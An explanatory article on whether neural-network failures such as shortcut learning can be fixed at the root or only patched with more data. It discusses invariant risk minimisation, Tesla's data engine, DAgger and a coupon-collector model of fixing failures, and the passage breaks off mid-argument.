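# Can deep learning failures be fixed at the root, or only patched with more data?

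## What is the difference between a root-cause fix and a patch in a neural network?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights from examples, and nobody writes the rules by which the network recognises a pedestrian or refuses a dangerous request. Such networks now steer cars, read X-rays and answer questions, and they sometimes fail in ways their builders did not foresee.

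Engineers disagree about how to fix a neural network's failures. One approach, which developed in work on self-driving cars, is to collect the failures, add similar examples to the training set and retrain the network. Critics call this patching and argue that some failures will keep returning in new forms until engineers change what produces them, especially when an adversary searches for failures or the system becomes more capable. Judging between these views requires knowing what could count as a "cause" in a neural network, which takes some background on training.

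### How a cow classifier ends up detecting grass

Suppose an engineer wants a program that tells photographs of cows from photographs of camels. She gathers training data, in this case labeled photographs. She picks an architecture, the arrangement of layers and connections that turns pixels into an answer. A loss function gives each answer a penalty, which is small if the network gave the right label a high probability and large if it did not. Gradient descent then calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands of times.

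Only the labels in this procedure refer to cows. If most of the cows in the images stand on grass, a rule based on green pixels lowers the loss nearly as much as one based on the animal's shape, and it is easier to find. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule like this, which does well on the standard test but fails under other conditions.

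The standard test doesn't show whether a network has learned to recognise cows or only the grass they stand on. Engineers hold back a random share of the photographs and measure accuracy on those to learn how well the network generalises, meaning how well it does on examples outside its training set. But the held-back cows stand on grass too. The flaw appears under distribution shift, when the pictures the network is used on differ systematically from the ones it trained on. Geirhos and colleagues reproduced the problem on a small scale with images of stars and moons. During training, the stars always sat in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. The network classified new images of the same kind easily but could only guess once the shapes moved, because it had learned positions. Geirhos and colleagues describe this as a failure to generalise "in the intended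 direction". Similarly, a network that detects grass generalises very well to new pictures of grass, including those without cows.

The cow itself comes from Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, who showed photographs to a commercial recognition service, Clarifai. For a cow on an Alpine pasture the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach its top five labels were things like "water" and "seashore", with no animal among them. Their main experiment put numbers on the effect, using cameras that biologists leave in the wild to photograph passing animals. A classifier got 19.06% of images wrong at camera sites it had trained on and 41.04% wrong at new sites in the same region, with the same species walking past. (The camels came later, in a thought experiment by Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*.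 Some papers since then, *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) among them, retell the cows and camels as an experiment that Beery and colleagues ran. They did not.)

Newer and far larger models have the same weakness. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 kinds of misleading context from questions about real images, such as an umbrella that suggests rain in a sunny street. None of the 15 vision-language models they tested, all from early 2025 or before, beat random guessing on the original images. This result somewhat overstates the problem, because the collection started from questions that one of those models had answered incorrectly. On newly generated images with the same misleading features, the best model scored 51%, compared with 82% on ordinary questions. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language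 Models* (2026) still treats background shortcuts as an open problem.

An engineer can't fix this by finding a faulty line, as in an ordinary program, because the preference for grass lies in the weights, mixed in with everything else the network does. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) split the internal activity of an aircraft classifier into features that a person can try to name, then switched off eight selected features one at a time. No prediction changed, because the evidence for each answer was spread over many features and many parts of the image. A bad habit is also hard to recognize in individual neurons. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026) looked for visual properties that would explain what individual neurons respond to in crop photographs. It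 confirmed 40.5% of the candidate explanations on a dataset where networks rely moderately on the background, but only 19.2% on one where they rely on it heavily.

### Four places to intervene

The obvious remedy is to add photographs of cows on beaches to the training data. This is a data-level patch, which changes only the training examples and targets failures that somebody has already observed. Grass becomes a slightly worse predictor of "cow" and sand a slightly worse predictor of "camel", so gradient descent shifts the weights accordingly. The engineer cannot tell from the beach photographs alone whether the network now relies on the animal itself or has merely learned that cows also appear on beaches.

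She could instead change the loss, an objective-level fix. The proposal of Arjovsky and colleagues starts by keeping photographs sorted by origin. Say that in one country 80% of the cows stand on pasture and in another 90%. To keep the sums easy, say also that camels are as common as cows and stand on sand in the same proportions. A green background then means "cow" with probability 0.8 in the first country and 0.9 in the second, while the shape of a cow means "cow" in both. The new loss is

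$$\sum_{e}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\lVert\nabla_{w|w=1.0}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

where $R^e(\Phi)$ is the average loss of the network $\Phi$ in country $e$. The second term measures how much that loss would change if one scaled the network's output up or down a little, using the multiplier $w$. It is zero only when the output already suits that country as well as any rescaling could make it. A score based on grass cannot suit both countries at once, so it incurs a penalty in at least one of them. A score based on shape can suit both. The constant $\lambda$ sets how heavily the penalty counts.

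*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) stresses that the method works only if the misleading correlation varies between the sets of data. If both countries had 80% pasture, the penalty would have no effect. Even with suitable data, results are mixed. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives a simple setting in which the method selects a predictor that does worse on new environments.

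A blunter change to the loss is to minimise the error of the worst-off group, say cows on sand, instead of the average error. Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that this does not work on its own in large networks, because they can fit every training image perfectly. The worst group's training loss then vanishes along with the average, leaving nothing to minimise. When they also limited how closely the network fit the training data, by penalising large weights more strongly or stopping training early, accuracy on the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points across three tasks.

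An architectural fix changes the structure of the network. For example, a convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position, and Geirhos and colleagues note that this design would have blocked the location shortcut in the stars and moons example. The grass shortcut has no equally neat fix. The closest is a two-stage system, in which a detector draws a box around the animal and a classifier receives only the contents of the box. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) proposed one for wildlife cameras, though it still needs some labelled images to train the classifier for a new region. In *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), giving older networks the object's box instead of the whole scene raised accuracy by roughly 20 to 30%. In the 2018 camera-site experiment, cropping to the animal cut errors by more than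 half, to 8.14% at familiar sites and 19.56% at new ones, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at new sites. A box around a cow still contains some grass, and the light and camera angle also change from site to site.

Last, she could try mechanistic repair, which means opening the network, finding whatever responds to grass and cutting its influence on the answer "cow". Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, do something close to this with a single weight. They copy the network and retrain the copy's last layer to recognise the background itself. They find the connection in the copy that matters most for that background, then reset the corresponding weight in the original. This requires knowing in advance that the background is the problem, and having a connection that serves the background and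 little else. When they tried to make a network forget the digit 3, they could not remove it completely, probably because a 3 shares its features with an 8.

Hakemi and colleagues also compare several kinds of fix on one benchmark, Waterbirds, a version of the cow problem that uses birds. Most of its waterbirds appear over water and most of its landbirds over land. The figures below give accuracy on the worst-performing of the four combinations of bird and background.

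| What changed | The same fix for the cow classifier | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary training) | None | 75.3% |
| The loss | Minimise the error on the worst-off pairing of animal and background | 91.4% |
| The last layer, retrained with the help of group labels | Relearn the final step from photographs labelled by animal and background | 92.9% |
| One internal weight | Reset the connection that matters most for grass | 93.2% |

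Three very different repairs score within two points of one another on Waterbirds. Their order changes on a benchmark of faces and hair colour, where the new loss scores 88.9% and the single-weight edit 84.9%, so the Waterbirds scores don't establish a ranking. Waterbirds also contains only one shortcut, which everyone knows about in advance, so it can't show how well a repair would work against a shortcut nobody has identified yet.

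### Is missing data the root cause?

Andrej Karpathy, who led the AI team at Tesla, gave the data view its best-known wording in an essay on what he called Software 2.0. He wrote that training "compiles the dataset into the binary" (quoted in Willison, 2022), where the binary is the finished network. He counts the architecture as part of the source code too, but argues that architectures and training systems have become a standard commodity, so most of the work now goes into the dataset. A stronger version of this view treats the dataset alone as the program. On that version, the cow classifier fails on beaches because its dataset contains no beaches, so missing data is the root cause and adding data is the root-cause fix.

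The strong opposing view is that each new photograph fixes one failure but leaves the cause in place. Gradient descent will still settle on whatever correlation is easiest to learn, so a model corrected for beaches will next fail on snowfields, and then on car parks. Geirhos and colleagues lend this some support. They observe that shortcuts do not disappear when datasets grow by orders of magnitude, and they write that "data alone rarely constrains a model sufficiently". But they also list cases where changing the training data blocked a particular shortcut. Their position is therefore closer to the moderate view that data can fix some kinds of failure, while others need a different loss, a different architecture or an internal edit.

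Yang and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen-2.5-VL-7b, on synthetic pictures containing some kinds of misleading context. Its accuracy on kinds held out of training rose from 35.2% to 78.4%. This improvement came from data alone, which counts against the strong view that more data can only patch the failures it covers. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model learned a general skill of attending to the whole scene. It may instead have learned to avoid the obvious answer, which was wrong for every question in the training set.

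A change to the training data can also be a root-cause fix. Jesse Hoogland, an alignment researcher, made this point about language models in a 2025 talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*. He argued that every technique now used to align a model with human wishes is an existing deep learning technique with different data. Pre-training and safety fine-tuning both train a model to predict the next word, first on internet text and then on well-behaved example answers. Reinforcement learning against an automatic checker of mathematics or code produces reasoning models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to make a chatbot helpful and polite, replaces the checker with human preferences. Models also rewrite their own training data to improve at mathematics, which engineers call synthetic data, and constitutional AI applies the same method using a list of moral principles.

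These methods don't divide neatly into patches and root-cause fixes. Human feedback is data, but engineers use it to train a reward model that then serves as the objective, so the fix involves both data and objective. The loss of Arjovsky and colleagues also involves both, since it has no effect until someone sorts the photographs by country. Hoogland thinks data matters most. He says that one architecture trained on two datasets yields two very different models, while different architectures trained on the same data often end up with similar internals. But he does not conclude that collecting failures is enough, because two models can behave identically throughout training and diverge once deployed. He wants a theory of which data produces which internal structure.

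### Four tests of a root-cause fix

A fix is better judged by its effect on the failure class, meaning all the failures that share one cause. The recorded failures are only a sample of that class. A root-cause fix removes the shared cause, which also prevents the failures nobody has seen yet. It can do this at any level, including the data. Four tests help to tell whether a fix has removed the cause.

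A root-cause fix also works on examples of the same failure that were not in the new training data. After retraining a cow classifier with photos of cows on beaches, an engineer should test it on cows in snow, car parks and kitchens. If accuracy has risen only on beaches, the retraining was a patch.

Random new backgrounds are a mild test. A fix should also survive an adaptive attack, which is designed against the specific defence it faces. An attacker who knows about the beach photographs will try other backgrounds until one works, or alter the pixels until the label flips, which produces an adversarial example. Geirhos and colleagues treat such attacks as the worst case of distribution shift for a given model. Because an attacker needs only one bad background, halving their number hardly protects a victim, although it helps a farmer a good deal.

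A root-cause fix also has to last when engineers train the network for new tasks or replace it with a larger one. If the next batch of photographs comes from dairy farms, grass will again help predict cows, and gradient descent can make the network rely on it again. Later training can also reverse an edit to a single weight. A changed loss lasts only as long as every later round of training uses it. The Waterbirds scores don't measure whether a fix lasts, because they describe a network at one moment.

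The fourth test counts regressions, which are new failures on cases that the model handled before. The Qwen model that did so much better on misleading pictures fell from 81.2% to 67.2% accuracy on ordinary ones. Mixing ordinary questions back into its training raised that to 74.5%, recovering about half of the loss, but accuracy on the misleading pictures then reached only 64.8%. Editing a model's internals involves the same trade-off. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) switched off background features in CLIP, a model that matches images to text, and allowed accuracy on other groups to drop by up to 4%. Some harm is probably unavoidable, because context is often good evidence. Hakemi and colleagues give the example of a seagull, which is easier to recognise over the sea. Similarly, a distant brown shape in a pasture is usually a cow, and a classifier that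 ignored the pasture would miss it.

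## How does a data engine make a network reliable?

Karpathy's essay on Software 2.0, his name for programs produced by training, was partly about the future of programming. O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2017), a digest from the week the essay appeared, picked out his prediction that many future programmers will collect, clean, label and visualise data instead of maintaining complicated code. According to Full Stack Deep Learning's lecture notes *Andrej Karpathy (Tesla)* (2019), the ordinary programming that remains will be done by people who build tools for the dataset, for example to flag pictures on which two labellers disagree.

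If missing data is the root cause of failures, debugging means finding out which examples are missing. A data engine is a loop in which a company searches for those examples and retrains the network after each deployment. Karpathy described Tesla's version in talks between 2019 and 2021. "You spin this data engine loop over and over," he said in one, which Morris summarised in *Tesla's Andrej Karpathy Talks Neural Networks & Tesla Autopilot*.

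### One turn of the loop

Stop signs can be hard to recognise, even though the standard American one is a red octagon on a post at the side of the road. Roboflow (2020), a company that sells computer vision tools, described difficult examples that Karpathy showed at a conference that year. Some signs stood behind other objects, and some were not on posts. Some had exceptions, so not every driver had to stop. Others, on school buses, swinging gates or road workers, applied only some of the time.

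More photographs of half-hidden stop signs may be enough to teach the network to recognise them. Exceptions, where a stop sign may not apply to the car, are harder because the network can recognise the sign perfectly and the car may still do the wrong thing. The labels then have to change from recording whether there is a sign to recording whether it applies to this car. "Your dataset is alive, and your labeling instructions are changing all the time," Karpathy said.

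The loop he described in 2021 would handle a stop sign behind some branches roughly as follows. A new network first runs in shadow mode, making predictions in customers' cars without controlling them. Software compares its predictions with the older network's predictions, the radar readings and the driver's actions (TechTalks, *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar*, 2021). If the driver stops at a junction where the network found no sign, the network may have missed one.

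A trigger is a rule that detects hints like this and marks the clip for collection. Tesla's engineers had written 221 triggers by hand, according to Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21*, and TechTalks reports that this took four months. Some triggers detect contradictions, such as conflicting readings of the same car from two cameras. Others detect situations engineers expect to be difficult, such as tunnel exits or cars with objects on top.

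One clip of one hidden sign won't teach a network much, so the engineers collect similar clips from the fleet. For stop signs, Tesla had its cars send back images of anything that was or might be one. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Fast Tracking Full Self-Driving Development With Advanced Neural Net Training Techniques* reported that this produced a sample of about 10,000 images. Retrieval takes the loop beyond the single failure because the sample contains other trees, angles and kinds of obstruction.

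A much larger network can label the clips offline, where it has more time than the network in a car. The car's network must respond immediately using only what has happened so far, while the offline network can process a clip both forward and backward. If a sign hidden by leaves comes into full view in the last second, the system can use that view to label the sign in earlier frames. Radar readings provide a check, and people correct the resulting labels.

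Engineers then turn the wrong predictions into unit tests, the programming term for small checks that a program has to pass. They add the new clips to the training set, retrain the network and send it back to the cars in shadow mode. By 2021 Tesla was running more than a million evaluations a week on code changes, according to *Tesla AI day 2021*, pharath's transcript of a company presentation. These tests catch regressions, where a retrained network loses an old skill, but only if somebody wrote a test for that skill.

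### What seven rounds produced

Tesla's best-documented use of the loop was a seven-round project to drop radar and estimate distance and speed from cameras alone. The final dataset held one million ten-second videos, or about 2,800 hours of driving, and filled 1.5 petabytes. It had six billion labelled objects, or 6,000 per video, so the count must include the same car in many frames. Dynamically Typed puts the fleet at a million cars, which means an average of ten seconds of video per car, so the loop discarded nearly everything the cameras saw. Later in 2021 Tesla gave larger totals for the same project, 2.5 million clips and ten billion labels, perhaps because it included material that the first release hadn't used.

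By Tesla's own measurements, the camera-only system missed fewer objects and raised fewer false alarms than the old combination of cameras and radar. Karpathy drew a bold lesson from this, saying that in his experience "success is guaranteed" with a large, clean and diverse dataset and a large network.

Ashok Elluswamy, another Tesla engineer, described one of the repairs at the company's presentation. A truck had dumped snow in front of a car's cameras, and early networks lost track of the vehicle ahead. The engineers collected similar moments from the fleet, including clips of all sorts of things falling off vehicles. Their automatic system labelled 10,000 clips within a week, which would have taken people several months. After retraining, the network kept track of the vehicle despite the snow. Tesla did the same for about 200 conditions.

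Elluswamy attributed the original failure to a lack of data, and the repair supports his explanation. But the extra clips could only help a network with a memory. Tesla's earlier networks processed each image separately, so they had no record of a truck seen a second earlier, however many snowstorm clips they trained on. Tesla had changed the architecture to store what the cameras had recently recorded. At the same event, Karpathy described neural networks as "just an upper bound", which a system approaches only with massive datasets.

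Some scenes are too rare to collect even with a million cars. Elluswamy's example was a couple running along a highway with their dog. Tesla built simulations of such scenes, which also provide perfect labels because the software sets the position of every object. The company also recreated real failures in simulation so that it could test later versions on them. By then the networks in its cars had trained on 300 million simulated images.

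### Why the loop should converge

The argument that this process ends in a reliable network has four premises:

1. A network does well on inputs that resemble many of its training examples.
2. When it fails, the usual reason is that it had too few examples of that kind.
3. A large fleet meets such inputs and can detect that the network got them wrong.
4. Training on those inputs, and on others like them, fixes them without breaking anything else.

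A little mathematics shows how strong the conclusion is if all four hold. Sort everything that can happen on the road into types, and let type $i$ make up a share $p_i$ of all situations. Suppose the network fails on each type until the fleet has met it once, after which the loop fixes it for good. After $n$ situations, the expected share of situations on which the network still fails is

$$\sum_i p_i\,(1-p_i)^n$$

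Here $(1-p_i)^n$ is the chance that the fleet has not yet encountered type $i$. For every type, this chance shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so the whole sum shrinks too. No one has to list the types in advance. How fast the sum shrinks depends on how much of the total lies in very rare types.

There is good empirical evidence that networks do well where they have many examples. Beery and colleagues' wildlife classifiers made half as many errors at familiar camera sites as at new ones. Tesla's approach relies on what TechTalks calls "direct fit", the idea that a network trained on a large, well-distributed dataset can do what critics think requires explicit reasoning about causes.

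Whether failures come from missing examples is also an empirical question, and Tesla's history is mixed. The snow case fits that explanation. In another case, a long vehicle stretched across five of the car's eight cameras, so a network that processed one camera at a time never received a view of the whole vehicle. More labelled pictures would not have supplied the missing parts. Tesla solved this by feeding all eight cameras into one network.

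The fleet certainly encounters strange things, such as the moving truck with inactive traffic lights on the back that Dynamically Typed suggests as the 222nd trigger. Detecting the resulting errors is harder, because a contradiction reveals a failure only when another source of evidence is correct. If the driver also overlooks the sign behind the branches, no trigger fires. An audience member asked Karpathy in 2021 whether a computer could invent the triggers. He doubted it, because general triggers would not match the real errors. That tunnels are difficult was something "that you as a person have to intuit". So in 2021, the errors Tesla's loop could find depended partly on which triggers its engineers thought of.

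The premise that fixes generalise and last is mostly an assumption. The formula takes the types as given, but in practice a type is whatever set of situations the network handles correctly after training on some of them, and nobody knows in advance how large that set is. Training on signs hidden by branches might also fix signs hidden by parked vans, which would make the loop faster, or vans might be a separate type. The formula also assumes that the shares $p_i$ are constant. New kinds of vehicle and new road signs change them slowly enough for a running loop to keep up, but an attacker can deliberately make a type that almost never occurs happen every time.

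### Relatives of the data engine

Training a model on its own mistakes is an older idea than Tesla. In *Example-Based Learning for View-Based Human Face Detection*, Kah-Kay Sung and Tomaso Poggio (1994) needed examples of non-faces, but almost everything in the world is not a face, so no one could assemble a representative set. They trained a detector, ran it on pictures without any faces and added its false alarms to the training set. Engineers call this hard negative mining. Like Tesla's triggers, it directs labelling effort to the cases the network gets wrong.

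DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, deals with a problem that arises when a network also acts. Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell introduced it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011). Suppose a network learns to drive by copying an expert, and on the expert's own route it makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step. A mistake takes it off the route, to places where it has no examples, and at worst it then gets every remaining step wrong. Over $T$ steps the expected number of errors can reach about

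$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1)\approx\frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}$$

A network that makes one mistake per thousand steps and cannot recover would make about five errors on a trip of 100 steps. If it could recover after each mistake, it would make only $\varepsilon T$, or 0.1. DAgger trains it to recover. The network drives, the expert labels what it should have done in the situations it reached, and these labeled examples are added to the training set for the next round. In a racing game, Ross and colleagues found that more laps of expert driving did not help, since the laps were all alike. With DAgger, the car stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds.

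DAgger shows a limit of shadow mode. While a person is driving, the network never encounters the results of its own errors. Its perception can still improve, but to learn to recover from those errors it has to drive, with a person ready to correct it.

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, generalised the approach beyond cars under the name data-centric AI. In a 2021 talk, *A Chat with Andrew on MLOps*, he compared teams that worked on the model with teams that worked on the data for the same industrial inspection tasks. For defects in steel sheets, work on the model left accuracy at 76.2%, while work on the data raised it to 93.1%. The gains from data were smaller on the other two tasks, at about three percentage points for solar panels and 0.4 for the third task. Factories have few images, and Ng recommended making the labels consistent before collecting more, which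 is a different emphasis from Tesla's.

Developers of language models run a similar loop after the first stage of training. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds, each with newly collected human preferences and new example answers, some written by the latest version of the model. As the model improved, Meta made the prompts harder and aimed them at areas where the model lagged. Karpathy sees the same dependence on coverage here as in cars. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, quotes him as saying that users are somewhat at the mercy of what the laboratories "happen to put into the mix". A model does very well on the kinds of task included in its reinforcement learning, but struggles with tasks outside its data.

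### The march of nines

Karpathy left Tesla in 2022, and by 2025 he was describing progress in more sober terms. Self-driving, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, is "a march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine. The next nines bring it to 99% and then 99.9%, and each costs the same amount of work. If one nine takes an amount of work $c$, the failure rate after work $w$ is

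$$10^{-w/c}$$

A constant amount of work, $c$, keeps dividing the failures by ten, which is good news for the data engine, but $c$ is large. Karpathy estimated that his five years at Tesla had covered two or three nines, or roughly two years per nine, and he said that more remained. He didn't say what the percentages refer to, which matters because a car that gets 99.9% of trips right is far better than one that gets 99.9% of seconds right. The data needed also grows even though the work stays constant, because after every nine the fleet has to drive about ten times as far to encounter the same number of failures.

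Tesla, Karpathy's old employer, still uses the method. Its driver-assistance system had passed seven billion miles by early 2026, and Teslarati quotes Elon Musk's prediction that a rival would find it "easy to get to 99%" and very hard after that. Competitors have concentrated on the part of the loop that Karpathy left to human intuition. In *Driving The Long Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue that simply scaling up data, models and computing power is too slow for rare and dangerous situations. Their driver-assistance company, Mobileye, therefore separates finding failures from fixing them, and has built an AI agent, Meteor, to find them. A second tool, Genario, simulates the scenarios that Mobileye wants to target, according to the company's *Diagnosing the long tail*.

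Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project, has automated the search as well. Waymo (2026) describes a "Critic", an AI system that checks millions of miles of real driving a week, along with tens of billions in simulation, and leaves the most complex cases to engineers. Without a good critic, the company warns, the driving system risks "grading its own homework". It is unclear how far the Critic removes that risk, because Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) explains that the same foundation model powers the driver, the simulator and the Critic, so a blind spot in that model could affect all three. Waymo doesn't rely on the loop alone. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), one of its executives also makes an argument about architecture, warning against competitors' growing reliance on a single network that handles everything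 from camera to steering.

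## How much failure data does the long tail demand?

If retraining a model on stop signs hidden by branches also fixes its failures on signs hidden by vans, a fleet has to encounter only one failure from each family. Otherwise it has to encounter them all, and some are very rare. Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026) calculated how much this difference matters in *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*. Most of them work at the chip maker NVIDIA. Theirs is a position paper, so it contains proofs but no experiments.

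### One failure at a time, or a whole group

Suppose a deployed system fails in $M$ distinct scenarios. In each round of the loop it meets one of the $M$ at random. If it still fails there, the developers attempt a fix, which works with probability $p_R$ and repairs only that scenario. When $r$ scenarios remain, a round removes one with probability $(r/M)\,p_R$, so the average wait is $M/(r\,p_R)$ rounds. Adding up the waits from $r=M$ down to $r=1$ gives

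$$\frac{M}{p_R}\Big(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1M\Big)=\frac{M}{p_R}\,H_M$$

where $H_M$, the $M$-th harmonic number, is shorthand for the sum in brackets. It grows slowly, from 2.9 for $M=10$ to 7.5 for $M=1000$.

With 1,000 scenarios and fixes that work half the time, the developers need about 15,000 rounds to fix every scenario. Mathematicians call this the coupon collector's problem, after a collector who needs one of every coupon and keeps drawing duplicates. The duplicates hardly matter at first. The developers fix the first 500 scenarios in about 1,400 rounds, but the last ten take about 5,900, including 2,000 for the very last one.

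If the scenarios fall into $K$ equal groups whose members share a cause, and one successful fix repairs a whole group, the same reasoning gives $(K/p_P)\,H_K$ rounds, where $p_P$ is the chance that such a fix succeeds. Chang and colleagues assume that $p_P$ is lower than $p_R$ because repairing a whole group is harder. For ten groups of 100 scenarios and $p_P = 0.1$, the formula gives about 290 rounds, roughly one fiftieth of the previous total.

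Group fixing takes no more rounds than one-by-one fixing when

$$\frac{K}{p_P}H_K\le\frac{M}{p_R}H_M,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad\frac{p_P}{p_R}\ge\frac{K\,H_K}{M\,H_M}$$

In the example, the right-hand side is about 0.004. Even if a group fix failed 499 times out of 500, the two methods would take about equally long. But this advantage depends on the groups being large. If the 1,000 scenarios formed 500 pairs, a group fix would have to succeed at least 45% as often as a single fix.

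The formula counts repairing 100 related scenarios at once the same as repairing one, though it probably takes more data and thought. A 50-fold difference in rounds therefore doesn't mean a 50-fold difference in total work. Chang and colleagues reply that every round takes a lot of work in itself, because people have to analyse incidents, label data and review each release. Each retraining can also introduce regressions.

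The factor also depends on counting rounds until the last failure is fixed. A company may care more about how often its system fails, and the gap is smaller by that measure. In the same example, group fixing removes 90% of the scenarios in about 230 rounds, 20 times faster than one-by-one fixing, which takes about 4,600.

All the scenarios in this model are equally common, which is surprising for a model of the long tail. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the results optimistic for both methods. Unequal frequencies would probably hurt one-by-one fixing more, because a team using it has to wait for the rarest scenario to appear, while a team that repairs groups can discover each group through its most common member.

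The most important assumption is that an ordinary fix repairs only the scenario that prompted it, which defenders of the data engine dispute. Tesla's engineers collected thousands of varied clips for a single kind of failure, so their method should fall somewhere between an ordinary fix and a group-level fix in the model. Chang and colleagues accept that a network may infer a broader rule after seeing enough rare cases, which they would represent as a smaller number of groups. Their theorems therefore show how much a group-level fix would help, but not that one is available.

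### A backlog that can grow

Developers also accumulate failures that they have seen but not yet fixed. In the model, after a failed attempt they move on to whatever comes up next. With one-by-one fixing, the expected backlog after $t$ rounds is

$$M\Big[\Big(1-\frac{p_R}{M}\Big)^t-\Big(1-\frac1M\Big)^t\Big]$$

The first power is the chance that a given scenario is still unfixed, and the second is the chance that it has never come up. The difference is the chance that the developers know about it but haven't fixed it. In the example, the backlog peaks at about 250 scenarios. With ten groups, it peaks at about 32.

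Chang and colleagues also consider badly chosen groups, where $K=M$ and every group contains a single scenario. They claim that the backlog is then still "no worse than that of reactive" fixing, their term for the one-by-one method. Their own formula contradicts this. The expected backlog under group fixing is

$$M\Big[\Big(1-\frac{p_P}{K}\Big)^t-\Big(1-\frac{p_P}{K}-\frac{1-p_P}{M}\Big)^t\Big]$$

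and setting $K=M$ turns it into the one-by-one formula with $p_P$ in place of $p_R$. Since they assume that $p_P$ is smaller, more scenarios remain unfixed and the backlog is larger after every round. With the numbers above it peaks at about 700 instead of 250, and clearing everything takes about 75,000 rounds instead of 15,000. Their proof that group fixing eventually has the smaller backlog doesn't cover this case, because it requires $p_P/K>p_R/M$.

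A team that puts extra effort into broad repairs for groups that turn out not to exist will do worse than a team that simply patches. One could defend the claim by treating a fix aimed at a group of one as an ordinary patch, with the same chance of success as any other. That would make the two backlogs equal, but it leaves out the extra effort.

### The fire truck and the school bus

Chang and colleagues use one example to argue that real failures form useful groups. In 2023 a car under automated control hit a parked fire truck with flashing lights. They found no later reports of such crashes and inferred that the developer had probably patched the problem. Then, they write, the same system had a "potentially fatal crash" in 2025 involving a parked school bus. In their view, both crashes had the same root cause, a failure to stop for public service vehicles parked in traffic with pedestrians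 nearby, and fixing that cause in 2023 would have prevented the second crash.

The 2025 event was a staged test. The cited source, Dnistran's *Tesla Model Y Driving On FSD Knocks Down Kid-Sized Dummies* (2025), describes videos of a Tesla driving past a stopped school bus with its stop sign out and hitting a child-sized dummy that moved into the road. The organisers repeated the test eight times with the same result. NVIDIA's *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time* (2026), the project page for the paper, describes a vehicle that "crashes into a parked school bus", but the car in the test did not hit the bus.

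The Dawn Project ran the test with two other groups that oppose Tesla, according to Engadget's *Tesla blows past stopped school bus and hits kid-sized dummies*. Its backer, Dan O'Dowd, has campaigned against Tesla's software for years and runs a company that sells software to carmakers. Accounts differ on whether the car braked. Dnistran reports that the car, travelling at about 20 mph, braked to a full stop but too late, and that some viewers doubted a human could have stopped in time. Jalopnik's *Tesla Running So-Called 'Full Self-Driving' Software Splatters 'Child' In School Bus Test* reports that the car classified the dummy as a pedestrian and did not slow down. On either account, the car should already have stopped for the bus.

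The real crash happened at around four in the morning on 18 February 2023, when a Tesla on Autopilot drove at roughly 70 mph into a fire truck parked across lanes of a Californian motorway, killing the Tesla's driver (Electrek, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*). But that car was a 2014 Model S. Autopilot on cars of that age relied on one forward camera, a radar and a Mobileye chip, and Tesla offered no upgrade to its later hardware. The test car was a new Model Y running version 13.2.9 of Full Self-Driving, and Tesla had released version 13 only for cars with its fourth-generation computer. Tesla stressed the age of the Model S in court, complaining that the lawsuit relied on technology from later vehicles (*Tesla Autopilot Lawsuit Will Continue After Crash Into Fire Truck*).

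The two events therefore involved different software on different hardware, so they aren't evidence that a fix for fire trucks failed to carry over to school buses. They may also be different kinds of failure. One car failed to stop for a stationary obstacle at motorway speed, while the other ignored a traffic rule and then reacted too late to a moving pedestrian. A category such as "large objects blocking a fast road" would include the fire truck case but not the school bus case.

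Developers can easily find a description that covers two failures after both have happened, but to prevent the second, they need the right description beforehand. Chang and colleagues propose to derive it by breaking down written requirements, such as driving handbooks and official safety guidance, into conditions the system must handle. They would place every new failure on the resulting map, which they call a "test space". They leave six problems open, including how to find all the relevant conditions and how to recognise them in a given failure.

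### Why rare situations are slow to learn

Encountering each failure even once is difficult, but Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye argue that a network which learns by imitating drivers needs far more than one encounter. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026), they trace the problem to ordinary driving, where several actions are often equally correct. A driver can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but a recording contains only one choice. Even if the network has correctly learned that half of all drivers go left, each new recording pushes it towards the side that driver chose. These pushes cancel on average, but never exactly, and they also disturb what the network is learning about rarer situations.

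If a rare situation makes up a share $p$ of the training examples, it appears about $pT$ times over $T$ training steps. Each time, it pushes the network's weights in the one direction they must move to handle it, so the useful signal is proportional to $pT$.

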